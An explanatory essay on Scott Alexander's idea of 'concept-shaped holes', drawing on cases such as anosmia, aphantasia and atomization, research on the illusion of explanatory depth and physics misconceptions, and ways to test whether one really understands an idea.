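# Concept-shaped holes: lacking a concept while believing you have it

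## What Scott Alexander's post argues

A person has a concept-shaped hole when they lack a concept and have no sign that they lack it. The phrase comes from Scott Alexander, the pen name of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander Siskind. He published *Concept-Shaped Holes Can Be Impossible To Notice* on his blog Slate Star Codex in early November 2017. In it, he argues that a person can hold a weak version of an idea, mistake it for the real one, and never find out.

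Two exchanges with readers led Alexander to write the post. In one, he had written about his experiences doing psychotherapy, and a commenter who had never met him guessed, admitting it was a guess, that he might be schizoid. Psychiatrists use this term for people who keep their distance from others and show little emotion. The commenter suggested that people did not get emotional around Alexander because they sensed that they could not reach him. Alexander replied that he seemed to have emotions and real relationships, and that a lack of either ought to be hard to miss, but then he thought of people who had missed things just as large.

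The other exchange was about postmodernism, a broad movement in philosophy and the arts whose followers distrust claims to objective truth. On November 1 Alexander had tried to explain it in *Postmodernism For Rationalists (my attempt)* (2017), which he later retracted because people he trusted told him it was not a good explanation. Some readers thought the attempt was useless because postmodernists were either stupid or muddled. Others asked why an amateur was attempting it. He answered the second group a day later in *Non-Expert Explanation* (2017). He wrote that an expert needs to explain what the thyroid is only once, but that complicated ideas are more like social skills, which no single book can teach. He recalled a mathematician who had only a weak grasp of a concept until he saw it in geometric instead of algebraic form, and another who had the opposite experience. If he is right,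 there are always many people who have not yet found the explanation that will work for them. In the post on concept-shaped holes, Alexander adds that they may not realize they still need one.

### Three missing experiences

Alexander starts with senses and feelings, drawing mostly on his older post *What Universal Human Experiences Are You Missing Without Realizing It?* (2014), and then turns to ideas. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist, questioned people about their mental pictures and discovered that some had none. These people had assumed that talk of seeing things in the mind's eye was metaphorical, and they had learned to use the metaphor so well that nobody with ordinary imagery noticed. Psychologists now call the condition aphantasia.

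The second case is a man with anosmia, the lack of a sense of smell, who told his story on the question-and-answer site Quora. As a boy he told his mother that dinner smelled great, held his nose over Brussels sprouts and bent down to sniff roses. When he was fourteen, a teacher asked his English class to describe the Garden of Eden using all five senses. He could imagine the look, feel, sound and taste of a peach, but for its smell he could come up with nothing except "good". Popcorn was good too, and garbage was bad, and that was as far as he could get. (In 2017 Alexander put the discovery in college, which seems to be a slip.)

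The third case is Alexander himself. He took high doses of SSRIs, a class of antidepressant, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and for about five years they dulled all his emotions. He understood that getting a birthday present was desirable and said it made him happy. In his 2017 account, he realized what had happened only when he came off the drugs and feelings suddenly overwhelmed him. His 2014 account fits the argument less well. In that version, he half noticed the change at the time but decided that other people were probably just overexuberant, and after coming off the drugs he spent several years getting used to feelings of normal strength, without any sudden realization. He therefore had a sign that something was missing and explained it away, which may be the more common way for such a gap to last.

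### Atomization and consumerism

The main example of a missing idea is atomization, the weakening of community ties in modern societies. When a high-school sociology teacher told Alexander's class that they lived in an atomized society, Alexander thought this was dumb. His family knew the next-door neighbors and had once been to their house for dinner. A couple of times a year, he went to an art night at a community center a few blocks away. His mother sometimes volunteered at his school.

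Alexander changed his mind over years. He read anthropology about primitive and medieval societies, where people barely had an individual identity and the community determined everything they did. He spent a little time in a village in a poor country. He also joined some subcultures, including the Bay Area rationalists, that were slightly but noticeably closer-knit than the suburb where he grew up. He did not see until then that people who complained of atomization had in mind a much stronger kind of community, one he had encountered so rarely that he could not imagine it.

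Each step of the mistake is reasonable. Other people use the word "community", and the student has something in his life that roughly fits it, so he assumes that is what they mean. He never feels confused, so he has no reason to ask. A student who had never heard the word would be better off, because he would have to ask. Alexander adds that his younger self could have taken a whole course on atomization and aced the test without learning what it was. He is not certain that he has learned it now. There may be a still closer form of community that books and a few good subcultures cannot convey, in which case he is repeating his high-school mistake.

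Alexander is unsure whether he understands the criticism of consumerism. Some of the same sociologists hold that capitalism makes people overwork at jobs they dislike to buy things they do not need, until their identities revolve around brands. His first reaction is relief that this is not happening to him, since he hardly watches television, tunes out online ads, owns little clutter and ignores most brands. But "we know the neighbors" had once seemed to him just as conclusive about atomization. Either he has escaped consumerism so easily that he never noticed the problem, or he has only a superficial idea of what the sociologists mean and will one day find it as important as he now finds atomization. He says he does not know which, and he could not tell from how the matter feels to him.

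### A hole and a shallow version

Alexander treats two different conditions as one. The boy who could not smell had no experience of smell at all. Alexander at school had a weak form of community and based his understanding of the word on it. Such an understanding is a shallow version, a weaker, nearby idea that a person attaches to a word and mistakes for the concept others mean by it. Alexander likens his mistake about atomization to his years on SSRIs, when he had something sort of similar to emotion where emotion should have been. A few paragraphs later, though, he compares the student of atomization to the person who cannot smell, as if both had the same kind of gap.

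A shallow version of a concept often keeps the hole hidden, as "good" and "bad" did for the anosmic boy. The 2014 post contains another example, which Alexander did not reuse. His friend Ozy had trouble knowing which foods to buy, and explained that the "liking" everyone talked about had seemed to be about popularity or status rather than pleasure. People talk about which foods they like many times a day, but hearing this had not corrected Ozy's misunderstanding.

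Someone who has only a weak form of community can look for a stronger one, as Alexander did, and notice the contrast. But someone who sorts smells into good and bad will not learn what a peach smells like by sorting more carefully.

### The advice

Alexander draws fairly modest advice from this for people who find a subject trivial and boring when many others find it important. They may have already absorbed its lessons, or it may be so far beyond them that they are not thinking on the same level as the people who discuss it. He grants that some fields may be empty, with members who insist on a depth that is not there, but he recommends that readers "err on the side of caution" before deciding so, because those who dismiss an idea too quickly will never come to understand it. His examples of ideas that can seem stupid at first but make sense after a lot of work are anarchism, reactionary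 philosophy, privilege and religion as a builder of communities.

Alexander asks people to leave open the possibility that a seemingly meaningless field has a meaning they have missed, so that if something clicks later they are not too embarrassed to go back. He does not tell them to keep looking for that meaning, which he writes rarely works, because a reader who already had the necessary concepts would have understood the field by now.

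Within days, Alexander himself questioned how much it means when an idea clicks. In *Does Age Bring Wisdom?*, written on November 7, 2017, his thirty-third birthday, he repeats that the high-level frames people use to organize their other concepts sound like platitudes to anyone not ready for them. He then lists what he has come to believe in the past ten years and notices that most of it is closer to elite opinion. He may have grown wiser, or he may be "just getting better socialized". He suggests that in medieval Europe he might have grown steadily surer that the Pope was right about everything. An idea that suddenly seems profound may have been profound all along, but the feeling could also come from spending years among people who admire the idea.

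### How solid the sense cases are

One commenter, Said Achmiz, did not believe the smell story. He asked how the boy could have known when to yell "gross" at a fart, and why he never ran one of the many easy tests. He also asked why the boy concluded that he had no sense of smell from being unable to describe smells, when hardly anyone can describe them except by comparison with other smells. Achmiz wrote that the whole story "stinks". Alexander replied that someone who had just used "stinks" figuratively should find it easier to believe that a person could call farts gross without smelling them.

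That is a good joke and a partial answer. It shows that people use smell words without smelling anything, which leaves open whether this particular boy did. A better answer came from Mark Eichenlaub, who turned up in the same comments to say that he was the man in question and the story was true. He could hear farts. The peach had not proved anything to him by itself; it had made him consider the hypothesis for the first time, and he then went back over the evidence of his whole life. Since then people who doubted him had tested him perhaps twenty times, for instance by blindfolding him and moving a stick of cinnamon under his nose, and he had always failed. (He can detect cigarette smoke, possibly through some other sense.)

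Other people have told similar stories. In *Scent Sentence Sentience*, Chandra (2026) recalls not knowing for the first eight years of his life that he could not smell, and then keeping it secret from his friends, his doctor and his parents. Rebecca Steinitz, who wrote about her own anosmia in The Millions' *Smells Like Words*, believed for years that smells were a poetic fiction invented for books, according to The Rumpus' *Steinitz's Sense of Smell* (2013). An anosmic commenter on Alexander's post had taken other people's remarks about smells as personal preference, and had also had trouble with food and eating that made sense only after discovering the anosmia. Until then, the commenter had no reason to connect these signs.

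For missing mental imagery there are surveys as well as stories. Researchers usually measure imagery with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, on which people rate how clearly they can picture things. Scores run from 16, a complete absence of imagery, to 80. In *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*, 1.2% of 3,049 participants had aphantasia and another 3% had hypophantasia, or faint imagery. When the researchers added data from earlier studies, for a total of 9,063 people, the figures came to 0.9% and 3.3%. Other estimates vary a good deal:

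| Source | Who counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery* | lowest possible score | 0.07% (2 of 2,871) |
| *Diversity of aphantasia* | score of 32 or below | about 3.7% |
| *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* | lowest possible score | 0.7% |
| *Living and learning with a blind mind’s eye* | people unable to form images at will | 2–5% |

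Estimates of how common aphantasia is vary partly because researchers use different cutoffs. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* shows that they also disagree about the definition. Some include imagery in the other senses, and others apply the term only when a person tries to form an image and fails. By most estimates, about one person in a hundred has no imagery at all, and faint imagery is several times as common.

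How late people find out is harder to establish. After a research team described and named aphantasia in 2015, the publicity brought them emails from more than 14,000 people, most of whom reported having had it all their lives, according to *Behavioral and Neural Signatures*. This suggests that many people had never had a name for the condition. But the emails don't show when each writer first suspected something, and people who write to a laboratory are not a random sample. In the stories about smell, the age of discovery ranges from eight, for Chandra, to the mid-twenties, for a friend of one of Alexander's commenters, but such stories leave out anyone who never finds out.

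### From senses to ideas

The sense cases show that a person can lack something large, talk as if he had it, and not notice for years. It is less clear how far this applies to ideas. A commenter called Bugmaster pointed out that people who can smell can prove it to someone who cannot, by smelling objects that both can see. In the cinnamon test, doubters were instead checking that Eichenlaub really could not smell, but the result was also one both sides could accept. Alexander replied that he could not think of a test that would have shown him at school that he did not understand atomization.

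Every reader of the post knows that smells exist, so the boy in the smell example is obviously the one with the gap. But with a disputed theory, people disagree about whether there is anything to perceive. Another commenter, Deiseach, brought up the emperor's new clothes. Someone who sees nothing where everyone else claims to see an elegant suit may be the only sane man or may be "the Guy With No Nose", and he can't use the smell analogy to work out which he is.

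The anosmia analogy makes missing concepts seem harder to acquire than they are. Eichenlaub still cannot smell, but he now understands what smell is for other people. Alexander's grasp of atomization improved partly through reading, which would not have improved an anosmic's sense of smell.

A commenter named Mark doubted that concept-shaped holes were a general problem. He had plenty of gaps in mathematics, but they never made him think an argument was dumb; he just saw that he did not understand it. He had the "dumb" reaction only where his emotions or identity were involved, as when he used to get angry about government debt. That probably explains some of the contempt for postmodernism. It does not explain why another commenter, whose identity was not at stake, heard yoga teachers say "move with your breath" for years and took it for filler, convinced of already doing it. The difference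 more likely lies in the vocabulary. People can tell when a mathematical term is unfamiliar, but everyone already has a use for words like "breath" and "community".

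## How to check whether you understand an idea or only its name

A person can know a word without noticing that he doesn't understand the idea it names, so he has to test himself on ideas he thinks he already has. He can start alone with pen and paper, and later test himself with other people and in other places.

### Explain it step by step

The first check is to write down how the thing works, showing how each step causes the next. People tend to find this harder than they expected. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to rate their understanding of how something works higher before they try to explain it than after.

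*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure for testing this. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores dropped, by 0.49 standard deviations in the two studies for which later researchers calculated the size of the drop.

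Ratings fell little or not at all for facts such as national capitals, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta, so overconfidence depends on the kind of knowledge. Later studies found that ratings did fall for political policies, economic issues and mental disorders. Education does not eliminate this overconfidence. In one study that Gaviria and Corredor cite, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, though not everyday things like WiFi.

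Some of the first ratings may be honest answers to an easier question. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, a person who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker wants to know how to connect a phone, not how radio waves work. People also seem to count what others know as their own. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes an experiment with made-up phenomena. Participants knew only the names of these phenomena, but they rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to get.

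A drop in confidence after trying to explain an idea is a poor guide to which idea you don't understand. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people explained one thing and then re-rated their understanding of several. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Control participants, who only copied out a text, lowered their ratings too, though by less. In Wilson's first experiment, ratings fell further for the devices people had not explained than for those they had. So if you try to explain atomization and come away feeling ignorant, that feeling is weak evidence about your understanding of atomization in particular. Your written explanation is better evidence, because it can show where you said that one thing leads to another but left out how.

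Explaining an idea exposes gaps in your understanding, but a shallow understanding may not have any. At school, Alexander could have written that atomization happens when people move away for work, fewer of them know their neighbors, and they get lonely. Each step follows from the last, but he would still have thought that one dinner with his neighbors proved his teacher wrong.

### Apply it to an unfamiliar case

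Applying an idea to a new case can reveal that your understanding of it is shallow, even if you can explain the old cases well. The best-known evidence is from physics, where teachers use a multiple-choice test called the Force Concept Inventory. David Hestenes and colleagues published it in 1992 to find out whether students understand the basic ideas of mechanics or hold a common misconception.

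Someone tosses a coin straight up. Ignoring air resistance, which forces act on it after it leaves the hand? Only gravity does, both on the way up and on the way down. The coin keeps rising because it was already moving, and gravity slows it. A common wrong answer adds an upward force from the throw that fades as the coin climbs, balances gravity at the top, and then becomes weaker than gravity.

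Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, shows why the common answer is wrong. If an upward force stronger than gravity stayed with the coin, the coin would speed up after leaving the hand. If the two forces balanced at the top, the coin's acceleration there would be zero, but it is 9.8 meters per second squared downward throughout the flight.

A student who believes in the fading push can still calculate how high the coin goes. The height is the speed squared divided by twice the acceleration of gravity, or 25 ÷ 19.6, which is about 1.3 meters. The formula holds only if gravity is the sole force, but the student can use it without noticing this.

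Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, found that his own students were doing something like this. They gave him very good evaluations and did reasonably well on difficult exam problems. According to *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, he was shocked when they scored hardly better on the "simple" Force Concept Inventory than on their midterm. Mazur has recalled that one student, who at least knew there were two sets of ideas, asked whether to answer the way he had taught them or the way they usually thought about these things.

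Harvard was not unusual. *Teaching vs. learning* cites data that the physicist Richard Hake collected from 62 courses with 6,542 students. In Hake's figures, traditional courses based on lectures and homework closed on average only about 23% of the gap between the students' starting score on the test and full marks. Courses in which students discussed and worked on problems in class closed about 48%.

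Mazur made the check a routine part of his teaching. *Learning from Physics Education Research* (2008) describes how he stops after five to seven minutes of lecturing and puts up a multiple-choice question whose wrong answers match common student errors. Students answer alone, see how the class voted, discuss the question with a neighbor and vote again. Anyone testing themselves can likewise commit to an answer before hearing what other people think.

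In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) report two experiments on how working with unfamiliar cases affects confidence. They showed future primary-school teachers in Germany a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. Some participants then spent up to half an hour applying the video's ideas to new examples, such as a car driving uphill. In the second experiment only, others went over the video's own examples again. Each experiment also had a control group that did no task. Everyone rated how strongly they believed they had understood and took a knowledge test.

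| Group | Belief after video (1–5) | Belief after task | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, new examples | 3.60 | 3.30 | 49% |
| Study 1, video only | 3.59 | no task | 50% |
| Study 2, new examples | 3.57 | 3.21 | 57% |
| Study 2, video's examples | 3.70 | 3.53 | 60% |
| Study 2, video only | 3.57 | no task | 49% |

New examples lowered people's confidence about twice as much as old ones did. They did not teach people more physics, at least in the first study, where both groups scored about the same. It is less clear whether confidence fell in the people who had overestimated their knowledge. In the first study, confidence correlated somewhat more closely with knowledge after the task (0.36) than in the video-only group (0.21), but with about ninety people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. In the second study, neither task group showed a reliable correlation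 immediately afterward. A month later, the two task groups combined did (0.50, compared with 0.03 for video only). By then, only 31 people remained in the task groups and 17 in the video-only group, which had known less from the start and was now the least confident.

This check is hard to apply to many ideas because experts may not agree on the right answers. Physicists agree about the coin, but two sociologists may disagree about whether a given town is atomized. Even where experts agree, a person can learn which label they would use without understanding the idea. Alexander pointed this out in the comments on Slate Star Codex. He already knew that people who talked about atomization considered his own community atomized, so he might have sorted communities the same way an expert would.

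### Say it back to someone who holds it

In the paraphrase test, you restate an idea to someone who holds it and keep revising until they agree you have it right. A commenter called AnonYEmous described how this would have gone for Alexander, who would say that atomization is X, Y and Z and be told that it is more like W, R and S. But, as AnonYEmous also noted, you first have to realize you have a problem.

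The test is also too easy to pass by giving a summary. If Alexander had told his teacher that atomization means the weakening of community ties in modern societies, the teacher would have agreed, and nothing would have changed. Duncan Sabien, a writer from the rationalist community, uses the word "sazen" for a phrase like this, which reminds people of an idea they already have but does not convey it to others. Because the phrase is accurate, the teacher fills in the rest from memory and wrongly assumes that the student has done so too.

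Elizabeth Newton demonstrated a similar mistake with music in her doctoral research at Stanford. She had people tap out well-known songs while others tried to guess them. The tappers expected listeners to guess correctly about half the time, because they could hear the tune in their heads. The listeners succeeded about 3% of the time. A teacher judging a summary is in a worse position than either group, because someone who already knows the idea can read it into the summary whether or not the writer understood it.

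The paraphrase therefore needs to include something that isn't in the summary, such as your own example or a guess about what follows. If the student had said, "We aren't atomized, because we've had dinner with the neighbors," the teacher would have had something to correct. Even then, agreement shows only that the student and teacher have the same idea, which could be a shallow version the teacher picked up from a textbook.

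### Look for a strong contrast

Alexander corrected his misunderstanding through societies very unlike his own, which he read about and visited for other reasons. You can also look for such contrasts on purpose. The commenter vV_Vv thought Alexander's teacher should have assigned reading about premodern life or about close-knit groups such as the Amish. Another, Jaskologist, recommended old books and quoted C. S. Lewis, who held that people in the past made as many mistakes as we do, but not the same ones. The contrast has to be large. Alexander would have learned nothing from a second suburb where people had dinner with the neighbors twice a year.

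The psychologists Kaidi Wu and David Dunning study hypocognition, the lack of a mental or linguistic representation for something, a term they take from the anthropologist Robert Levy. Hypocognition is broader than a concept-shaped hole, because a person may know that a word or idea is missing. In their 2018 review, *Hypocognition*, they conclude that people cannot be expected to notice when they are in this state. In *Unknown Unknowns*, in Scientific American, they add that people have to step outside the familiarity of their own culture to recognize it.

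The article argues from examples, some of them weak. In 1806 the merchant Frederic Tudor shipped ice to Martinique, where nobody wanted it. Wu and Dunning say this was because the islanders had no concept of refrigeration. But people who can't store ice have a good reason not to buy it, even if they understand refrigeration. Wu and Dunning also write that a third of people with type 2 diabetes are hypocognitive of the illness, noticing blurry vision, a dry mouth and frequent urination without connecting them. Surely many of these people have heard of diabetes but have not thought of it as an explanation for their symptoms. They are more like Mazur's students, who had the formula but did not see that it applied.

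People can also draw the wrong lesson from a contrast. A village in a poor country differs from an American suburb in income, policing, religion and family size as well as in community, and a visitor may focus on any of these. Wu and Dunning also warn about hypercognition, the opposite of hypocognition, in which people apply a familiar concept where it does not belong. Their example is a heart specialist, who is more likely than other doctors to diagnose heart disease. Similarly, someone who has just returned from the village may see atomization where there is none.

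### Name a dispute

One way to check whether you have an idea is to name a real dispute in which someone went wrong for lack of it. For instance, people sometimes argue about whether a raise that puts you in a higher tax bracket can leave you worse off. If the rate is 20% up to $50,000 and 30% above that, someone whose income rises from $50,000 to $50,100 pays the higher rate only on the last $100, so they owe $30 more in tax and keep $70. Anyone who can find the mistake in the claim that this raise leaves them worse off has the idea of a marginal rate, whether or not they know the term.

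A person can also understand an idea but give it the wrong name. If enough shoppers giving up chicken would make a store order less, then one of them must be the shopper whose choice triggers the smaller order. This is a reply to the claim that one shopper who gives up chicken makes no difference because stores order in bulk. Some people call this reasoning the intermediate value theorem, but that theorem is about continuous functions and does not apply to whole numbers of chickens.

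The check can fail when the other person knows something you don't. A worker who turns down a raise may understand tax brackets and know that the raise would put them over the income limit for a benefit. It can also fail because someone with a concept-shaped hole can easily name a dispute. Alexander could have named his disagreement with his sociology teacher, and he would have said that the teacher was the confused one.

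### Who can write the test

A commenter objected that Alexander's argument was unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Alexander had no test that his schoolboy self could have used. He wrote that to work out which questions to ask, "you would have to understand atomization already."

Commenters proposed some questions anyway. David Friedman suggested asking how many of your neighbors you know by name, how many you have shared a meal with, and what their children are called. These questions would not have worried Alexander as a schoolboy, because he knew the family next door, had eaten with them, and had no idea what a low score was. Friedman wanted people to compare their answers with those from another community, so his questions work only for people who have already found one that differs from their own.

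Another commenter, Lasagna, asked about heavier obligations: who would feed your pets for a week, how you would react if a neighbor disciplined your child, and who would lend you money if you lost your job. Typing the list made Lasagna acutely aware of how weak the bonds in their own community were. These questions would have been harder for the schoolboy to answer too, since people who see each other at a couple of art nights a year don't usually lend each other money.

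Even so, the commenter TheApiary doubted that most versions of such a test would have convinced him. He would have said that his family wasn't that close to the neighbors but he had plenty of other friends, and asked what this had to do with his place in the modern world. TheApiary also didn't see why anyone would keep asking other people what smelling is like unless they already suspected their own experience was different.

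One commenter objected that Lasagna's questions measure trust. Much of the developing world has more crime and corruption and less trust than rich countries, so by this test it would count as more atomized, the reverse of what the sociologists claim. A person needs to know what atomization is to tell whether this result is a flaw in the questions or a discovery about poor countries.

Shea Levy thought that Alexander had put the burden on the wrong person. In Levy's view, people who want to convince others of atomization should recognize that it is easy to misunderstand, and should write the tests themselves. The Force Concept Inventory came about this way. Hestenes and his colleagues understood force and knew what students tend to believe instead, so they could offer the mistaken answers alongside the right one. Once a sociology teacher had met a student who thinks that one dinner at the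 neighbors' house is enough, the teacher could write a similar question about atomization.

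## How to judge an idea that seems empty to you but matters to others

An idea that matters to other people may seem empty to you for several reasons. You may have absorbed it so long ago that it now seems too obvious to mention. You may lack the concept and be judging a shallow version of it. Or the idea may be empty and its admirers mistaken. The idea seems trivial in each case, so it is hard to tell from your own impression which explanation is right.

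Alexander's example is *After Virtue* (1981), in which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that modern people still use moral words but have lost the traditions that gave those words their meaning. MacIntyre begins with an imaginary society that destroys its science and later pieces together fragments of it, so that people talk about neutrinos without knowing what the word means. Alexander reviewed the book and found it very confused. He recalls on Slate Star Codex that MacIntyre kept announcing an important insight and then delivering platitudes and tangents. But the book had won awards and impressed important philosophers, so Alexander asked himself whether it was empty and only he had noticed, or whether MacIntyre was saying something difficult that he had not understood yet.

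It is also possible that MacIntyre has a real insight but explains it badly, or that Alexander understood the book and was right that its argument fails. A commenter, dansimonicouldbewrong, imagined a book about the wonderful properties of the equation 7 + 3 = 10. A reader who finds such a book stupid may understand every page but see no point in thinking about it.

Alexander had the same doubt about postmodernism. He noted that even postmodernists think some of their colleagues are making it up. This counts slightly in the field's favor, because it suggests that insiders see a difference between good work and bad, though they may just dislike their rivals. The commenter fortaleza84 proposed testing this with a hoax like Alan Sokal's. In 1996 Sokal, a physicist, got the cultural studies journal *Social Text* to publish an article he had filled with nonsense. If insiders can't tell parody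 from real work, an outsider has some reason to think there is no difference. But one hoax shows only that it fooled one group of editors, and they may have trusted a physicist to be right about physics. It would be fairer to mix several parodies with real papers and ask many insiders to sort them.

### How long to keep looking

Bugmaster, the commenter who called Alexander's approach unfalsifiable, thought it gave people no way to know when to stop trying to understand an idea. If you can never tell whether postmodernism is profound or mumbo-jumbo, Bugmaster argued, you might as well assume whichever is easier to think about. Bugmaster imagined Alice, who can't smell, and Oscar, who can. Alice has to keep an open mind, but Oscar has to actually be able to smell and be willing to demonstrate it. If he only tells her to try harder to believe in smell, she will eventually, and reasonably, get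 tired of listening.

In Bugmaster's view, someone who asks the right questions in good faith, looks for evidence and finds none may dismiss an idea. If Alexander had dismissed atomization after such a search, he would have been wrong but justified. This seems right, since nobody can investigate everything forever. But it excuses only dismissals that follow such a search, and Alexander at school had not searched. He had thought about his neighbors for a moment and decided that his teacher was wrong.

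"Unfalsifiable" is also too strong, because Alexander did eventually discover his mistake through books and a village, though he could not have found it by thinking about how well he understood the word. The commenter TheRadicalModerate pointed out that people in ordinary life mostly learn from evidence that shifts their confidence a little at a time.

Alexander and Bugmaster differ little in practice. Neither wants people to keep studying a field that has given them nothing, but Alexander wants them to be able to come back to it. Another commenter, C. Y. Hollander, suggested saying "Postmodernism makes no sense to me" instead of "Postmodernism is nonsense". A casual reader loses nothing by saying this, but a student deciding whether to spend a year on postmodernism still has to guess whether it is worth studying.

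Shea Levy, who wanted believers in atomization to write the tests for it, gave another reason for putting the burden of proof on them. People who aren't convinced can't know in advance when it is worth trying to "Get Out Of The Car". The phrase comes from Alexander's short story *Universal Love, Said the Cactus Person* (2015), in which a big green bat keeps telling a man to get out of the car, and the man keeps trying to do it by driving somewhere. An idea may still be good even if its believers fail to make the case, because someone who understands it might be bad at explaining it or have no interest in persuading you.

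### Ideas that only feel deep

Alexander's advice to err on the side of caution relies on other people's admiration as a sign that an idea has depth. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that this sign can be misleading, because readers often judge a passage to be profound when they have failed to understand it. If they trust the author, they assume an obscure passage is worth the effort and take its difficulty as a sign of how much it contains. Their admiration gives other readers a reason to trust the author, so the author's reputation can keep growing even if nobody understands the passage.

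The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested something similar with single sentences in 2015. They used websites that string impressive words together at random, producing lines such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) describes one of their experiments, in which 198 people rated statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). In another, students rated the random sentences about 2.6 on average, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and roughly a quarter of the students gave an average rating of 3 or more.

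Craig Dalton objected in a 2016 commentary that a reader can find real meaning in a sentence even if nobody put it there. Pennycook and colleagues replied that this does not change how the sentence came about. Both points seem fair. Participants may also have assumed that a researcher would not show them gibberish, and a rating of 2 is not a strong endorsement. The experiments do show that people can find a sentence deep when nobody meant anything by it, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens to a whole field, whose members have years to notice.

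A field can also fool itself when its writing is clear. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated communities of scientists 2,301 times. Each scientist was a small neural network that ran experiments in an artificial world, built a theory to predict the results and could copy parts of other scientists' theories. The scientists could judge a theory only by the data they had collected, but Louis and Dubova had created the world and could also compare each theory with the truth.

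The simulated scientists generally overrated their theories, and did so more as the world became more complex. They overrated them even when they did not copy one another. Some overrating is unavoidable, because they graded their theories on the same data they had used to build them. But it was greater in communities that strongly preferred to copy whichever theories looked most successful.

Copying theories that looked successful did get rid of bad ones, but it also led communities to settle on similar theories too early to find the best ones. Among the worst quarter of theories, the median error was 114 in communities that strongly preferred successful-looking theories and 168 in those with no such preference. Among the best quarter, it was 88 with the preference and 68 without it, even when the communities with the preference were good at recognizing which theories were better.

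If real fields work like the simulation, an idea's popularity is some evidence that it isn't terrible and much weaker evidence that it is excellent. The simulated scientists overrated their theories even though they had no gurus and no reputations to protect, so a community can overrate its ideas without either. Those theories still had some merit, and the same may well be true of a famous book that leaves a reader unimpressed.

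### Ask what its holders can do

A commenter named stucchio suggested judging an idea by what people can do once they have it. Someone with a useful general concept should be unusually good at coming up with certain insights. Stucchio's example was building simple probability models. Several times, when someone was struggling with a problem, stucchio wrote down an equation and told them to solve it with a standard computer method, which worked. They did not need to understand the equation to see that the problem was solved. Stucchio then asked what people who discuss atomization or postmodernism are good at that others are not.

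An invented example shows why this is better evidence than being told that you don't understand. Suppose you have read about a theory and found it trivial. You think there is a 40% chance that you have already absorbed it, a 30% chance that you lack the concept and a 30% chance that the theory is empty.

A friend who believes the theory tells you, "You don't get it." You would expect to hear that 30% of the time if you had absorbed the idea, and 90% of the time if you lacked it or it was empty. Multiplying the starting probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% by the chance of hearing the remark in each case gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.27. Dividing each by their total, 0.66, gives about 18%, 41% and 41%. You are now less confident that you have absorbed the idea, but the remark doesn't help you tell whether you lack it or it is empty, because believers in an empty idea would say the same thing.

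Suppose instead that you watch whether people who hold the theory solve a new problem that you can't. The chance that they do is 60% if you lack a real concept. It is only 10% if you have absorbed the idea, since you could probably solve the problem too, and 10% if the idea is empty, since they might be lucky.

| Explanation | At the start | If told "you don't get it" | If they solve it | If they fail |
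|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have absorbed it | 40% | 18% | 16% | 48% |
| You lack it | 30% | 41% | 72% | 16% |
| It is empty | 30% | 41% | 12% | 36% |

If they solve it, the chance that you lack the concept rises from 30% to 72%, and if they fail, it falls to 16%.

Neither result helps you decide whether you have already absorbed the idea or it is empty, because the odds between those two stay at 4 to 3. The distinction matters if you plan to tell people the idea is nonsense, but not if you only want to know whether to keep studying, since you have nothing to gain from that in either case. To tell the two apart, you could look at people who have never encountered the idea. If they make mistakes that both you and its believers avoid, you have probably absorbed it.

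The test works only for ideas that help people do something an outsider can recognize. Suppose a real concept would let its holders solve your problem 15% of the time. If they fail, the chance that you lack the concept falls only from 30% to 29%. People can also succeed for reasons other than the concept. For example, those who build probability models tend to be good at mathematics, so it is better to compare them with equally able people who don't use such models.

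### The dispute over *Kenshō*

In January 2018 Valentine, an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, published *Kenshō* on the rationalist forum LessWrong. He wrote that he had experienced enlightenment the previous September. He called it kenshō, the Rinzai Zen term for a first glimpse that shows someone the way but falls short of complete enlightenment. He had spent months trying to share what he had seen and had mostly failed.

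When Valentine told people that everything was fundamentally okay, even death, some wrongly took him to mean that nothing matters, and others that enlightened people always feel good. He compared the problem to a world where people have forgotten how to look up from their phones. You text your friend Alex to look up, and Alex sends back a photo of the phone, then scrolls to the top of the chat. Valentine thought that people's minds put an unfamiliar idea into the closest category they have, which "creates an impression of understanding that actually blocks the ability to understand". He called the skill they were missing "Looking".

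This closely resembles Alexander's argument about shallow versions, but Valentine neither cites Alexander's post nor uses his phrase. One commenter, without naming Alexander, asked whether Looking was the skill of noticing "concept-shaped holes". Another mentioned "Scott's green bat", a reference to the short story.

Valentine's account was hard for skeptics to dispute. He held that anyone who thought they recognized what he meant was probably, in his metaphor, still looking at their phone. When skeptics suspected that he had only had a feeling of profundity, he said this sounded to him like the claim that science is just another religion. He might have been right, but someone with a false insight could have said the same things.

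Said Achmiz, who had also doubted the story about the boy who couldn't smell, wanted a demonstration. He compared Valentine to someone who announces a new baking technique and an amazing cake, then refuses to serve it because he wants to talk about the technique. *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, from a later argument about Achmiz, calls this his "show me the cake" principle.

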